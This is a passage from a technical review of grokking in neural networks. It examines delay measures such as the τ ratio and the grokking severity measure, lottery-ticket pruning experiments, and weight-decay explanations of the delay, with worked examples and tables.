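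A change that makes the rule easier to learn may shorten both times, and τ then understates the benefit. Suppose such a change cuts t_gen from 10,000 to 5,000 and t_mem from 500 to 400. Generalisation now takes half as long, but τ only falls from 20 to 12.5. It is hard to say how often this happens on modular arithmetic. In many of those runs, test accuracy is very low at t_mem, so the rule can have done little to help fit the training set.

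### Small and missing denominators

A small t_mem makes τ sensitive to measurement errors. Even with perfect measurement, τ doesn't show how many steps the delay lasted. A network that memorises at step 20 and generalises at step 40 has τ = 2, and so does one that memorises at step 20,000 and generalises at step 40,000. Few people would call the first case grokking, but a cut-off based on τ alone would treat both cases alike, so it makes sense to also require a minimum difference between the memorisation and generalisation times.

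Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, warns about a similar problem with a different ratio. Truong tracked the effective rank of a network's embedding, roughly the number of independent directions the network uses to represent its input numbers. In the simpler, non-transformer networks, this rank was three to five times as high at t_gen as after much longer training. But in some runs the rank settled, stayed level for a while and then collapsed a second time. Dividing by a value from the last tenth of those runs would have inflated the ratio. Truong proposes checking that the denominator has settled before using it. The equivalent check for τ would be that training accuracy stays above its threshold after t_mem.

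If a network never memorises its training set, t_mem and the three measures are undefined. If it memorises but doesn't generalise within a budget of T steps, the run is censored, and we only know that τ is greater than T / t_mem and the difference is greater than T − t_mem. These limits depend on the choice of T as much as on the network. With t_mem = 500, stopping at step 10,000 gives τ > 20, and stopping at step 100,000 gives τ > 200. A censored run with τ > 20 certainly has a larger τ than run D, which has τ = 15, but a censored run with τ > 10 may or may not.

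### Averaging ratios

The ordinary average of several ratios can be misleading. *Pitfalls and Possibilities in the Analysis of Biomass Allocation Patterns in Plants* illustrates this with two plants, one with twice as much shoot as root and the other with twice as much root as shoot. Their shoot-to-root ratios are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25, wrongly suggesting that such plants tend to have more shoot than root. Averaging the logarithms of the ratios and converting back gives the geometric mean, which here is 1, the sensible answer.

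The same thing happens with τ. Suppose two seeds both generalise at step 4,000, but one memorises at step 100 and the other at step 400. Their ratios are 40 and 10, with an ordinary average of 25. Dividing t_mem by t_gen instead gives 0.025 and 0.1, which average 0.0625, or 1/16. So the typical ratio is either 25 or 16, depending on which time goes on top. The geometric mean gives 20 both ways. It also equals the geometric mean of t_gen (4,000) divided by the geometric mean of t_mem (200), so the figures in a paper that uses geometric means throughout will agree with each other.

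*Analyzing lognormal data*, a practical guide to data whose logarithms follow a bell curve, applies the same idea to comparing groups. It recommends reporting the ratio of the two geometric means with a confidence interval, and says the difference between ordinary means is rarely useful for such data. Most papers use too few seeds to tell whether grokking times follow this pattern, but the times can be very lopsided. Four seeds of Manir and Rupa's two-layer network generalised, with an ordinary average t_gen of 73,750 steps and a geometric mean of about 45,600. The ordinary average is more than twice the time that each of the three fastest seeds needed.

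Taking logarithms does not account for the fifth seed in that experiment, which never generalised and is missing from both averages. Logarithms are also more practical for τ than for m or the difference. When a network generalises with no delay, τ = 1 and its logarithm is 0, which can be averaged with the other runs. But m and the difference are both 0, which has no logarithm, so anyone averaging the logarithm of either would have to drop every run without a delay.

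### When the difference is the better measure

The difference is more useful to someone who is paying for the training. It is the number of steps spent after the network fitted its training set, which can't be calculated from τ without t_mem. Run B has 4,750 fewer of these steps than run A but the same τ. Run C has only 500 fewer than A and half the τ, yet it costs as much as A because t_gen is the same. (Steps are a fair measure of cost only when the networks and batches are similar in size, since a step of a larger network takes more computing.) Someone deciding when to give up on a run also needs the difference, because at t_mem they have to decide how many more steps to allow.

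Some theories predict the difference directly. In their paper on first-passage prediction, Truong and colleagues treat the delay as the time that weight decay takes to shrink V, the sum of the squared weights, from its value at memorisation (V_mem) to a lower level (V*) at which test accuracy rises:

t_gen − t_mem ≈ log(V_mem / V*) / (2κηλ)

Here κ is a correction for the AdamW optimiser, measured at about 0.24 for a one-layer transformer. With η = 0.001, λ = 1 and a V_mem four times as large as V*, the formula predicts a delay of about 2,900 steps, regardless of t_mem. If the network memorised at step 200, τ would be about 15, and if it memorised at step 400 with the same V_mem, τ would be about 8. Testing this theory with τ would therefore mix its prediction with whatever determines t_mem, which the formula does not model.

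Truong and colleagues use a relative measure to score their predictions. Across 26 runs whose delays spanned a 41-fold range, the average error was 17.7% of the actual delay. Dividing by the delay keeps the longest runs from dominating the score, which is also an advantage of τ, and avoids the problems with t_mem.

The theory of Xu and colleagues favours the difference less clearly. They prove that training error falls below a target before a certain step and that test error stays high until a later one. They state their result as a lower bound on the difference, but dividing the later step by the earlier one would also give a lower bound on the ratio.

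### The grokking severity measure

Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, use the whole of both accuracy curves instead of two crossing times. Their grokking severity measure (GSM) is the average gap between the curves over a run of T epochs:

GSM = (1/T) × the sum of |training accuracy − test accuracy| over all T epochs

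This applies if test accuracy is at least 95% at the end of the run. Otherwise they set GSM to 0.

To see how it relates to the other measures, imagine that training accuracy jumps from 0 to 100% at t_mem and test accuracy does the same at t_gen. The gap is 1 between the two times and 0 everywhere else, so

GSM = (t_gen − t_mem) / T

The measure is then the delay difference divided by the length of the run. For runs A and B, counting in epochs, it depends on T as follows:

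| Run length T | GSM of run A | GSM of run B |
|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 0 | 0.53 |
| 10,000 | 0.95 | 0.475 |
| 20,000 | 0.475 | 0.24 |
| 100,000 | 0.095 | 0.0475 |

Run A scores 0 if it stops at epoch 9,000, because it hasn't generalised yet. If it stops at epoch 10,000, it scores 0.95. After that, its score falls as training continues, although its delay is fixed. Scores are therefore comparable only between runs of the same length. Cullen and colleagues' baseline runs all last 100,000 epochs, so their scores can be compared within the paper, but not with scores from shorter runs.

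Even at a fixed length, GSM doesn't distinguish a shorter delay from faster learning. Run B's GSM is half of run A's, just as its difference is. Cullen and colleagues report that severity falls at higher learning rates, but part or all of that fall could come from a general speed-up.

A score of 0 is also ambiguous, because it can mean either that the two curves rose together or that the network never generalised. If a change in settings causes more runs to fail to generalise, the average severity may go down. Reporting the failures separately, as Manir and Rupa do for the difference, would avoid this.

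Two more features of real curves affect the score. The first is the height of the plateau. In Manir and Rupa's example run, test accuracy stayed at about 20% for most of the delay, so each of those steps adds about 0.8 to the sum. On a task with two possible answers, guessing gets 50%, so each step on the plateau adds only about 0.5 and the same delay produces a lower score. The second is any gap that remains at the end. If a network finishes with 100% training accuracy and 96% test accuracy, every later epoch adds 0.04, and the score approaches 0.04 as the run gets longer. In a run of a million epochs, the entire delay of run A would contribute less than 0.01.

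GSM needs no threshold for training accuracy, however, and it reflects changes that the two crossing times miss. If a network generalises and later relapses for a while, as many of Hampton and colleagues' networks did, its t_gen stays the same but its GSM goes up. Multiplying GSM by T would give the area between the two curves, which keeps this advantage and removes most of the dependence on run length. For run A, the area is 9,500 epochs whether training stops at epoch 10,000 or at epoch 100,000.

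## Pruning rate

Minegishi and colleagues measured the delay ratio τ at different pruning rates k, where k is the fraction of a network's weights removed, and found that τ was lowest at k = 0.7. They posted their paper in October 2023 and published the final version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025. Some of the details below come from an earlier account of the same work, *Grokking Tickets* (Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo, 2023).

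They conclude that a network on the plateau is searching for a good set of connections. Their pruned networks clearly generalise much sooner, but it is harder to establish that this search is the reason.

### The lottery ticket hypothesis

A trained network usually has far more weights than it needs, and researchers can often delete most of them with little loss of accuracy. Frankle and Carbin (2018) found in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* that the smaller network could have been trained on its own from the start, if it kept the right connections and began with the same random values they had in the full network.

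Frankle and Carbin hypothesise that a large network with random weights already contains small subnetworks, which they call winning tickets, that can match the full network's accuracy after a similar amount of training. A network with more connections contains more possible subnetworks, so it is more likely that one of them has favourable starting weights. Some of the winning tickets they found also learned faster and generalised better than the full network, so the idea might be relevant to grokking.

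The usual way to find a ticket is to train the full network, delete the smallest weights, reset the rest to their initial values and train again. Researchers often repeat this over several rounds, deleting a few more weights in each. *Random Initialization of Gated Sparse Adapters* (2025) notes that researchers got the method to work on larger networks, including transformers, by resetting the weights to values from slightly later in training. Minegishi and colleagues reset the weights to their initial values and prune only once.

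### The experiment

Their procedure has four steps:

1. Train a network from random weights until it generalises.
2. Remove the fraction k of its weights with the smallest absolute values.
3. Reset the remaining weights to their initial values. The result is a grokked ticket.
4. Train the ticket on the same data, and measure t_mem and t_gen in this second run.

The main task is addition modulo 67. The network trains on 40% of the 4,489 sums in the table, or about 1,796. It turns each number into a list of 500 values, adds the two lists and passes the result through 48 hidden neurons. Both runs use AdamW with η = 0.001 and λ = 1.

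At k = 0.6, the ticket generalised after about 5,000 epochs, compared with more than 25,000 for the full (or "dense") network. Other pruning rates helped too, including 0.1 and 0.3. The layer sizes imply that the dense network has about 115,000 weights, so the main results look like this:

| Pruning rate k | Weights left (approximate) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 115,000 | generalises after about 25,000 epochs |
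| 0.6 | 46,000 | generalises after about 5,000 epochs |
| 0.7 | 34,500 | lowest τ |
| 0.81 | 21,900 | generalises even without weight decay in the second run |
| 0.9 | 11,500 | does not generalise |

τ is lowest at k = 0.7, and so is the number of epochs until generalisation, which the earlier version of the paper also plots. The position of the minimum therefore doesn't depend on t_mem. But because the memorisation time rises with k, τ exaggerates how much sooner the tickets generalise.

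The rise in t_mem does support the paper's claim that the tickets don't simply learn everything faster, because they memorise later and generalise sooner.

The exact figure of 0.7 is less certain. The tested rates appear to be 0.1 apart, so the best rate could be anywhere between about 0.6 and 0.8, and it could easily differ for another network or task.

Minegishi and colleagues suggest that the network at k = 0.9 has too little capacity. They may be right, but the network still has more than six weights per training sum. Pruning in a single step could also be the problem, because it may remove connections that gradual pruning would have kept. They note that repeated pruning matters most when very few weights are left. The result at 0.9 is therefore a limit for single-step pruning, and smaller networks that generalise may exist.

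Grokked tickets also generalised sooner in a one-layer transformer and on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. The transformer was more sensitive to the pruning rate. It generalised completely only at suitable rates, and heavy pruning delayed or prevented generalisation.

### Tickets from earlier in training

In another experiment, Minegishi and colleagues took tickets from the same kind of network after 2,000, 10,000, 16,000 and 28,000 epochs, always with k = 0.6. All the tickets fitted the training set early in their second run. Later tickets had higher test accuracy, but those taken before about epoch 25,000, when the dense network generalises, did not generalise fully.

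This is probably their most informative comparison, because the tickets have the same number of weights and come from the same procedure, so the main difference is how far the original network had got in training. The gradual improvement also fits Nanda and colleagues' finding that the general method develops during the plateau, well before test accuracy jumps.

The transformer results are less clear-cut. A ticket from epoch 10,000, which Minegishi and colleagues place in the transition between memorising and generalising, generalised only slightly later than tickets from epochs 16,000 and 28,000. So the original network can contain a useful set of connections before it has finished generalising.

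Pruning does not reduce total training in the main experiment, because finding the ticket first requires training the dense network until it generalises. Minegishi and colleagues pruned the dense network after 30,000 epochs, so a ticket that then needs 5,000 epochs brings the total to 35,000, compared with about 25,000 for training the dense network alone. The t_gen in the ticket's ratio includes only the epochs of the second run.

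The ticket also starts with a great deal of information from the first run. Its mask records whether to keep or remove each of 115,000 weights. At k = 0.6 it can hold about 110,000 bits, while the answers to all 4,489 sums take only about 27,000. The mask is therefore large enough to carry over much of what the first network learned, even though the reset erases the learned values of the weights. That doesn't mean the mask stores the answers, and the first network never trained on the test sums.

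### Controlling for the weight norm

Removing weights lowers the weight norm, and according to several theories, networks generalise when their norm becomes small enough. Pruning might therefore help only by giving the network a smaller initial norm.

To test this, Minegishi and colleagues multiplied all the initial weights of a dense network by a constant, chosen to match the ticket's weight norm (L2 norm) in one case and its L1 norm, the sum of the weights' absolute values, in the other. If a ticket keeps 40% of the weights and their initial sizes are typical, the constants are about 0.63 for L2 and about 0.4 for L1. The ticket generalised before both rescaled dense networks, and the result was the same for the transformer.

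So a smaller starting norm is not enough to explain the speed-up. The norm later in training might still help explain it, because the dense network's weights can grow back while the ticket's removed weights stay at zero.

Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, found that t_gen changed much more when they held the weight norm at a different value than when they changed it once. They first measured the norm at which a small network trained on modular addition normally generalises. In one experiment, they rescaled the weights once after memorisation, to between 70% and 130% of that norm, and then let training continue. The median t_gen varied by a factor of only 1.2 because the optimiser soon brought the norm back. Starting with a small norm and then training freely also made little difference. When they instead held the norm fixed at between 90%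 and 115% of its usual value, t_gen varied by a factor of 7.3.

These results suggest that a dense network with rescaled initial weights should take about as long as usual to generalise, even if the norm strongly influences the delay. The dense network's slower generalisation compared with the ticket is therefore only weak evidence against norm-based explanations in general.

Minegishi and colleagues also tracked the norms during training. In the final version of the paper, the L2 norms of the ticket and the dense networks end up at similar values while their L1 norms differ. In the earlier version, they describe the ticket's L2 norm as larger than the others, which fits poorly with the idea that a smaller norm makes it faster. But a network with 60% fewer weights might also generalise at a different norm from a dense one. A stronger test would be to hold both networks at several fixed norms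 throughout training and check whether the ticket still generalises sooner.

### Controlling for sparsity

Perhaps any network with fewer connections would generalise sooner. Minegishi and colleagues checked this by pruning networks before training, in four ways:

- Random pruning removes weights by chance.
- SNIP keeps the weights whose removal would change the training loss most, judging from the gradient.
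- GraSP scores weights by how their removal would affect the gradients available for later learning.
- SynFlow uses no data, and scores each weight by the strength of the paths through the network that include it.

All four pruning methods did worse than the dense network, and the more elaborate ones sometimes did worse than random pruning. Having fewer connections is therefore not enough to improve on the dense network, and choosing them poorly does harm.

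The comparison isn't quite equal, since the grokked ticket comes from thousands of epochs of training and these four masks are made without any. The ticket from epoch 2,000 also comes from a trained network, so it is a better match, and it also fell short. The masks may also differ in how many weights they keep in each layer. The grokked ticket comes from ranking the weights of all layers together, which can prune one layer much more than another, whereas random pruning removes about the same share from each. Shuffling the ticket's mask within each layer would preserve those proportions but randomise which weights are kept. If the shuffled ticket still generalised quickly, the exact connections would matter less than Minegishi and colleagues suppose.

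*The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) reports that updating a random subset of the weights is enough to fine-tune pretrained language models with reinforcement learning, provided the subset is large enough. But those models have already learned a great deal, unlike a network starting from random weights.

A good mask may also depend on the starting weights. *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (2026) compares tickets with random masks that keep the same number of weights in small artificial networks. In both cases, about 37% of the possible locations for a feature began within one error of a usable pattern. But the locations that encoded a feature after training had begun that close more often in the ticket (69%) than in the random mask (55%). These networks were not trained on modular arithmetic, but the result gives reason to doubt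 that a ticket would work equally well with any initial weights.

### Generalising without weight decay

Weight decay has a large effect on grokking, so Minegishi and colleagues also trained the ticket without it. They raised the pruning rate from k = 0.8 to k = 0.9 in steps of 0.01 and found that 0.81 was the highest rate at which the ticket still generalised fully. According to the earlier version, it did so about as quickly without weight decay as with it.

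They conclude that weight decay helps a network find good connections and becomes unnecessary once it has them. But the first run used weight decay, which helped determine which weights became small enough to remove. Pruning may also replace part of its effect in the second run. Weight decay keeps pushing unhelpful weights towards zero, while pruning at k = 0.81 permanently fixes 81% of all weights at zero. With so few weights left, memorising the training answers may also be harder.

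The result also depends on the network's design. Minegishi and colleagues found no pruning rate at which the transformer generalised fully without weight decay. At rates from 0.1 to 0.5, its test accuracy was close to the 1.5% expected from guessing, and at 0.9 it was low again. They suspect that removing the smallest weights is a poor way to find tickets in a transformer.

### Learning which connections to keep

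Magnitude pruning chooses the connections after training. Edge-popup, a method from Ramanujan and colleagues, learns them directly and never changes the weights. Each connection has a score, which starts at random, and the network uses only the connections whose scores are in a chosen top percentage. After each pass, the method updates the scores:

new score = old score − α × (∂L/∂I) × Z × w

Here w is the fixed weight of the connection, Z is the signal entering it, I is the total input of the neuron it leads to, L is the training loss, and α is the step size. The score goes up if the connection's signal (Z × w) would push the neuron's input in a direction that lowers the loss. Otherwise the score goes down, and the connection may drop out of the network.

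Minegishi and colleagues compare this learned pruning with ordinary weight decay, and conclude that choosing connections can turn a memorising network into a generalising one without changing its weights. This is good evidence that a mask can hold a general solution, but it doesn't show that ordinary training works by searching for such a mask. Edge-popup trains one score per connection, instead of the weights, on the same training set, so it has about as many adjustable numbers as normal training.

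In this comparison, the run with weight decay generalises by epoch 1,400, while the dense network in the main experiment needs about 25,000 epochs with weight decay. The two set-ups must differ in some important way, so the comparison can't show how learned pruning would affect the delay in the main experiment.

### Does "good structure" explain the delay?

Minegishi and colleagues argue largely by elimination that the arrangement of the connections must explain the speed-up if neither a smaller norm nor fewer connections does. But the norm control covers only the start of training, and ruling out two explanations would not establish a third anyway. The appeal to "good structure" could also be circular if the only sign that a structure is good is that networks with it generalise quickly.

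Some independent evidence comes from modular addition, where the grokked ticket's mask has regular, repeating patterns that match those in the trained weights, while the masks from pruning before training have none. Repeating patterns make sense here because Nanda and colleagues found that a transformer solves this task by treating the numbers as positions on a circle.

They also tracked how the set of large weights changed during training on two other tasks, using the Jaccard distance, which is 0 when two masks keep the same connections and 1 when they have none in common. The masks changed as test accuracy rose. But they computed the masks from the weights, so any large change in the weights could alter the masks, whether or not it caused the network to generalise.

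Hidajat, Stoll and An (2026), in *Grokking as Structural Inference*, repeated the ticket experiment with a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using five seeds. They compared the ticket with an unpruned network that started from new random weights and had an added penalty on its attention, the part of a transformer that determines which input symbols it uses. The penalty pushed attention towards the two numbers and away from symbols such as the plus sign. This network generalised at least as early as the ticket. In a transformer, then, much of a ticket's benefit might come from directing attention to the relevant symbols.

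This can't be the whole story for Minegishi and colleagues' main network, which has no attention and always receives both numbers. The penalty also gives away part of the answer, since the researchers have to know which symbols matter. Penalties that only made attention more concentrated, without specifying where, helped less but still beat weight decay alone. Sparsity of this kind does seem to be useful in itself, unlike the random removal of weights. (Hidajat and colleagues define the delay as the first epoch with 99% test accuracy, which is t_gen, so their comparison doesn't show what happened to τ.)

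A more direct test is to specify the good structure before any network has learned it. Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, did this for the task of combining permutations of five objects. The network represents each of the 120 permutations by a list of numbers, so each position in the list has a pattern of 120 values, one per permutation. Jeong and colleagues used only the symmetry of the task to derive 16 basic patterns that should be enough to solve it, then restricted the network to combinations of these patterns.

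All 20 unrestricted networks memorised the training set by step 390, but their median t_gen was 64,050, compared with 150 for the restricted networks. Shifting the initial weights towards 16 random patterns by the same amount gave no speed-up, so the speed-up depends on which patterns the weights are concentrated on. The restricted network also generalised without weight decay, much like the ticket at k = 0.81.

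In *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, Howe (2026) also gives the network a structure in advance, derived from the task's answers, and concludes that the effect on the delay depends on which structure is used. The controls include a structure that is coherent but wrong for the task.

Jeong and colleagues also tried extracting the structure from a trained network, which is closer to using a grokked ticket. They kept the 16 strongest directions in its representations and trained a network restricted to those. The restricted network generalised, but its test accuracy stalled at 97%, so a structure copied from a trained network can evidently be useful but incomplete.

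With mini-batch training, the unrestricted networks memorised and generalised almost together, so τ was already close to 1. The 16 patterns still made generalisation 74 times faster, but τ had almost no room to fall and would reflect almost none of that improvement.

These experiments make it more plausible that the right structure can remove the delay, at least on tasks with this kind of symmetry, but they don't show that grokked tickets work this way. For modular addition, the equivalent of the 16 patterns is a pair of waves, a sine and a cosine of the same frequency. A researcher could measure how much of a ticket's representation consists of a few such waves right after the reset, and compare that with the same measurement for a shuffled mask. If the two were equally far from the solution, the ticket's advantage would have to come from something later in training.

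## Why weight decay and learning rate should affect the delay

Truong and colleagues explain the grokking delay as the time weight decay takes to shrink the weights of a network that has memorised its training set. Each step shrinks the weights by a fraction ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay coefficient, so the delay should depend on both.

Three papers by the same researchers examine this idea. The norm-separation paper came first. The first-passage paper derives a prediction from the idea (a "first passage" is the moment when a changing quantity first reaches a given level). *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* tests what happens when the weights can't shrink.

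### From shrinking weights to a delay

After memorisation, nearly all the training answers are right, so there is little error left to correct and the gradient is small. If we ignore it, each step just multiplies the weights by (1 − ηλ). V is the sum of the squared weights, so each step multiplies V by (1 − ηλ)², which is about 1 − 2ηλ. If V_mem is the value of V at memorisation, then t steps later

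V ≈ V_mem × e^(−2ηλt)

Now suppose that test accuracy rises when V reaches some threshold V*. Setting V = V* and solving for t gives the delay:

t_gen − t_mem ≈ log(V_mem / V*) / (2ηλ)

Here log is the natural logarithm. With η = 0.001 and λ = 1, V halves about every 350 steps. Halving η or λ doubles the delay. The starting size matters much less because the delay depends on its logarithm. For example, a network that starts at 25 times V* takes only twice as long as one that starts at 5 times V*.

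Ignoring the gradient is safe for plain gradient descent but not for AdamW. In the one-layer transformer in Truong and colleagues' first-passage paper, the weight norm at memorisation is about 109, and weight decay reduces it by about 0.109 per step. The gradient is about 0.05, and plain gradient descent would multiply that by η = 0.001, making its effect negligible. But AdamW divides each weight's gradient by its recent typical size, so a weight can move by about η per step however small the gradient has become. If all of the roughly 220,000 weights moved that far, the combined step would be about 0.47 long, more than four times the reduction from weight decay.

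### The correction for AdamW

For this reason, Truong and colleagues measure how fast V shrinks under AdamW. They fit an exponential curve to V between t_mem and t_gen, and define κ as the measured rate divided by 2ηλ. The delay becomes

t_gen − t_mem ≈ log(V_mem / V*) / (2κηλ)

For the one-layer transformer, the median κ over 39 runs was 0.24, so V shrank about four times more slowly than the simple derivation predicts. For a network without attention, κ was 0.21. Two versions of a two-layer transformer gave 0.37 and 0.175, although they had almost the same number of weights. They differed in details such as whether they used LayerNorm, a component that rescales internal signals to a standard size. Nobody has yet derived κ from AdamW's settings, so it has to be measured for each type of network.

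This seems to contradict the earlier norm-separation paper, in which Truong and colleagues found that V shrank at a rate of 1.41ηλ and concluded that AdamW speeds up the shrinkage. A κ of 0.24 means a rate of 0.48ηλ, about a third of that.

Most of the disagreement comes from how the two papers compared and fitted the rates. The earlier paper compares its rate with ηλ, the rate at which the weights themselves would shrink without a gradient. V is a sum of squares, so without a gradient it would shrink at 2ηλ, and 1.41ηλ is about 30% slower than that. So both papers found that AdamW slows the shrinkage.

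The fitted curves also differ in that the earlier one includes a floor and the later one doesn't. AdamW keeps moving the weights, so V levels off above zero. Fitting a curve with no floor averages the fast early fall with the nearly flat end, which makes the rate look slower. When Truong and colleagues added a floor in an appendix to the later paper, κ for the one-layer transformer rose to 0.55, which is a rate of 1.1ηλ. The remaining gap between 1.1 and 1.41 might come from the training set-up. The later experiments trained on 40% of the table and used all of that data in every update, while the earlier ones trained on 50% in batches of 512.

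κ = 0.24 is therefore not a fixed property of AdamW. It is an average over the stretch from t_mem to t_gen, and it depends on how close V gets to its floor in that time. According to the theory that Truong and colleagues borrow for this, the floor is proportional to η/λ. Raising the learning rate or lowering weight decay would then raise the floor, and if it rose as high as V*, V would never reach the threshold.

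### What this implies for τ

To get from the delay to τ, we also need to know how t_mem depends on the settings. The simplest assumption is that t_mem = a/η for some constant a, so that doubling the learning rate halves the memorisation time. This is exactly true in the linear model of Levi and colleagues. Then

τ = 1 + (t_gen − t_mem) / t_mem ≈ 1 + log(V_mem / V*) / (2κaλ)

The learning rate cancels in the ratio because it speeds up memorisation and shrinkage equally, but weight decay remains because it speeds up only the shrinkage. Truong and colleagues state their results for the delay difference, so this formula for τ is an inference from their work.

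In the following invented example, κ = 0.24, V_mem is five times V*, and the network memorises at step 200 when η = 0.001, so a = 0.2:

| η | λ | t_mem | Delay difference | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 200 | 3,350 | 17.8 |
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 200 | 6,700 | 34.5 |
| 0.0005 | 1 | 400 | 6,700 | 17.8 |
| 0.0005 | 2 | 400 | 3,350 | 9.4 |

Halving λ and halving η have the same effect on the difference, but only halving λ changes τ. The first and last rows have the same product ηλ and therefore the same difference, but τ is about half as large in the last row. The relative grokking gap, m, is exactly proportional to 1/λ here, so it is slightly easier to check than τ.

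These numbers are fairly realistic. In the one-layer transformer, V_mem was about five times V* and τ was about 15.

Each step of the argument could fail, however, starting with t_mem = a/η. If t_mem is instead proportional to 1/η^b, then m is proportional to η^(b − 1) / λ. As η rises, τ falls if doubling the learning rate shortens memorisation by less than half (b < 1), and rises if doubling shortens it by more than half (b > 1). High learning rates can also make training unstable, and then t_mem may not follow any simple rule.

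The formula also assumes that weight decay has no effect on t_mem, but weight decay works against memorisation from the first step. If it increases t_mem, a higher λ lowers τ in two ways, and τ falls faster than the formula predicts.

The example also holds the ratio V_mem / V* constant, although V_mem itself varies widely. When Truong and colleagues raised λ from 0.1 to 1, V_mem fell from 13,419 to 2,648. The value at which V settled after generalisation also fell, from 1,942 to 266, so the logarithm of their ratio only varied between 1.9 and 2.4. The assumption works in this range because the two values fall together. It fails completely at λ = 2, where both values were about 600, leaving no gap for V to close.

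V_mem also depends on when a network memorises. In the same paper, nine of ten seeds memorised at step 800 with V_mem at about 3,900, and the tenth memorised at step 1,200 with V_mem at 2,256, because weight decay had acted for longer. Truong and colleagues present this seed as support for their theory, because its predicted delay of 988 steps was the shortest (the others ranged from 1,203 to 1,368) and was close to its actual delay of 1,000. But the average delay across all ten seeds was also 1,000 steps, so this network didn't generalise any sooner after memorising than the others did on average.

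Even if every assumption holds, η and λ alone don't determine τ. One-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 97 with η = 0.001 and λ = 1 had a τ of about 2 in the norm-separation paper and about 15 in the first-passage paper. The formula allows for this because a and V_mem can differ, but it doesn't explain why they do.

### A proof for ridge regression

Xu and colleagues prove a version of the argument for ridge regression, which fits a linear model while penalising large weights. Their model multiplies each of d input features by a weight and adds the results. The correct answers come from a "teacher", a model of the same form whose weights are fixed. The number of training examples, n, is smaller than d.

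With fewer examples than weights, the training data can't determine all the weights. Suppose the second feature is 0 in every training example. The second weight then has no effect on any training answer, so the gradient never changes it. In general, the undetermined directions are combinations of weights, but they behave the same way.

The two kinds of direction shrink towards their final values at very different speeds:

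- In directions that the training data determine, the gradient and weight decay both act. The remaining error falls by a factor of at least 1 − ηs/n − ηλ per step, where s measures how well the data cover the direction they cover least.
- In the other directions only weight decay acts, and the factor is 1 − ηλ. When λ is small, these weights stay close to their random starting values for a long time.

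The training error depends only on the first kind, but the test error depends on both, because new examples can have non-zero values where the training examples had only zeros. So the model fits its training set early but still gives poor answers on new examples until weight decay has removed the leftover starting weights.

Let t₁ be the last step at which the training error is at least ε, and t₂ the first step at which the test error is at or below c. The theorem states that, with high probability,

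t₁ ≤ n log(B) / (2ηs)

t₂ ≥ log(A) / (4ηλ)

B depends on the initial weights and ε. A depends on c and the teacher's weights, and increases with the number of extra weights (d − n) and their initial size. Neither A nor B depends on η or λ. Xu and colleagues also prove that the test error eventually falls below ε. The proof requires enough training examples, enough extra weights, a learning rate low enough for stable training, and a small λ.

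Dividing the second bound by the first gives

t₂ / t₁ ≥ s log(A) / (2nλ log(B))

The learning rate cancels, as it does in the formula for τ, leaving a lower limit on the ratio that is proportional to 1/λ. The true ratio could be larger and could change with η.

Xu and colleagues' main experiment has 100 examples and 1,000 weights, with η = 1 and λ = 0.0001, and they derive sharper bounds for its randomly generated data. With a standard estimate of s (about 0.47), t₁ is at most about 1,500 steps and t₂ is at least about 12,000, so the ratio is at least 8. Halving λ raises the lower bound on t₂ to about 24,000 steps and leaves the upper bound on t₁ unchanged. The times they measured changed with λ as the bounds predict.

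The theorem proves that slow shrinkage can cause a delay, but in ridge regression the excess weight is left over from the random initial weights, whereas in Truong and colleagues' account it belongs to a memorising solution. A ridge regression model that started with all its weights at zero would have no excess weight to remove.

The experiment also sets the model an easy task. The teacher's outputs have an average square of about 0.001, and any error of 0.01 or less counts as success, so a model that always output 0 would pass. "Generalising" therefore consists almost entirely of removing the effect of the initial weights. The model's features are also fixed, whereas a network that learns modular addition has to learn a suitable representation of the numbers.

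### How well the formula predicts the delay

In the first-passage paper, Truong and colleagues took κ = 0.252 and V* = 2,501 from runs with p = 97, η = 0.001 and λ = 1. V* was the median V when test accuracy first reached 50%. They kept both numbers fixed and predicted the delay in other runs from V_mem, which is known as soon as the network has memorised its training set.

| Runs predicted | Number of runs | Average error |
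|---|---|---|
| One-layer transformer, other values of η and λ | 26 | 17.7% |
| The same, plus a network without attention | 34 | 18.0% |
| The same, plus other primes | 46 | 23.3% |

t_gen varies by about 20% between seeds, so the error in the first row is about as low as anyone could expect. The formula is least accurate for small primes, with errors of 46% for p = 67 and 70% for p = 53.

Truong and colleagues point out that V* is lower for small primes, at about 1,200 for p = 53, so V has further to fall than the formula assumes. This explains only part of the error. With the correct V* and a typical V_mem for that prime, the formula gives a delay of about 3,600 steps, but the networks took about 8,100 steps to generalise. Something else must also slow them down, perhaps the small training set of about 1,100 sums.

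The delays in the first row differ mostly because η and λ do. Across the nine combinations of η and λ, the median t_gen runs from 1,400 to 45,550 steps, but t_gen multiplied by ηλ stays between 2.8 and 4.9. A rule that made t_gen proportional to 1/(ηλ) and ignored the norms would also do fairly well. These runs are therefore good evidence for the ηλ part of the formula, but much weaker evidence for the norm term, log(V_mem / V*).

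Direct evidence for the logarithm is mixed. In the first-passage paper, Truong and colleagues fitted the delay as a power of the log norm ratio. The exponent was −0.91 instead of the expected 1, and the fit explained only 8% of the variation. In the norm-separation paper, they compared predicted and measured delays for 49 runs with seven different primes and found a correlation of 0.91. This agreement is much better, but a larger prime also means more training examples, which could shorten the delay for other reasons.

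The formula predicts when V first reaches V*, but in some networks V doesn't stay there. Truong and colleagues trained the two-layer transformer without LayerNorm with 30 seeds, and 29 of the networks reached 95% test accuracy between steps 2,040 and 4,240. In nine of these, V fell below V* and then grew again, which briefly lowered test accuracy. These nine took 27,840 steps on average to reach 99%, the usual threshold for t_gen. The formula works for all 29 networks at a threshold of 95%, but fails for these nine at 99%.

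### Stopping the weights from shrinking

Good predictions don't show that the shrinking causes the network to generalise. V might just fall at the same time as something more important happens. To test this, Truong and colleagues interfered with the training of the one-layer transformer as soon as it had memorised its training set, with three seeds for each condition:

| Change at t_mem | Generalised within 30,000 steps |
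|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 |
| Weights multiplied once by 0.9 | 3 of 3 |
| Weight norm frozen | 0 of 3 |
| Weight decay switched off | 0 of 3 |

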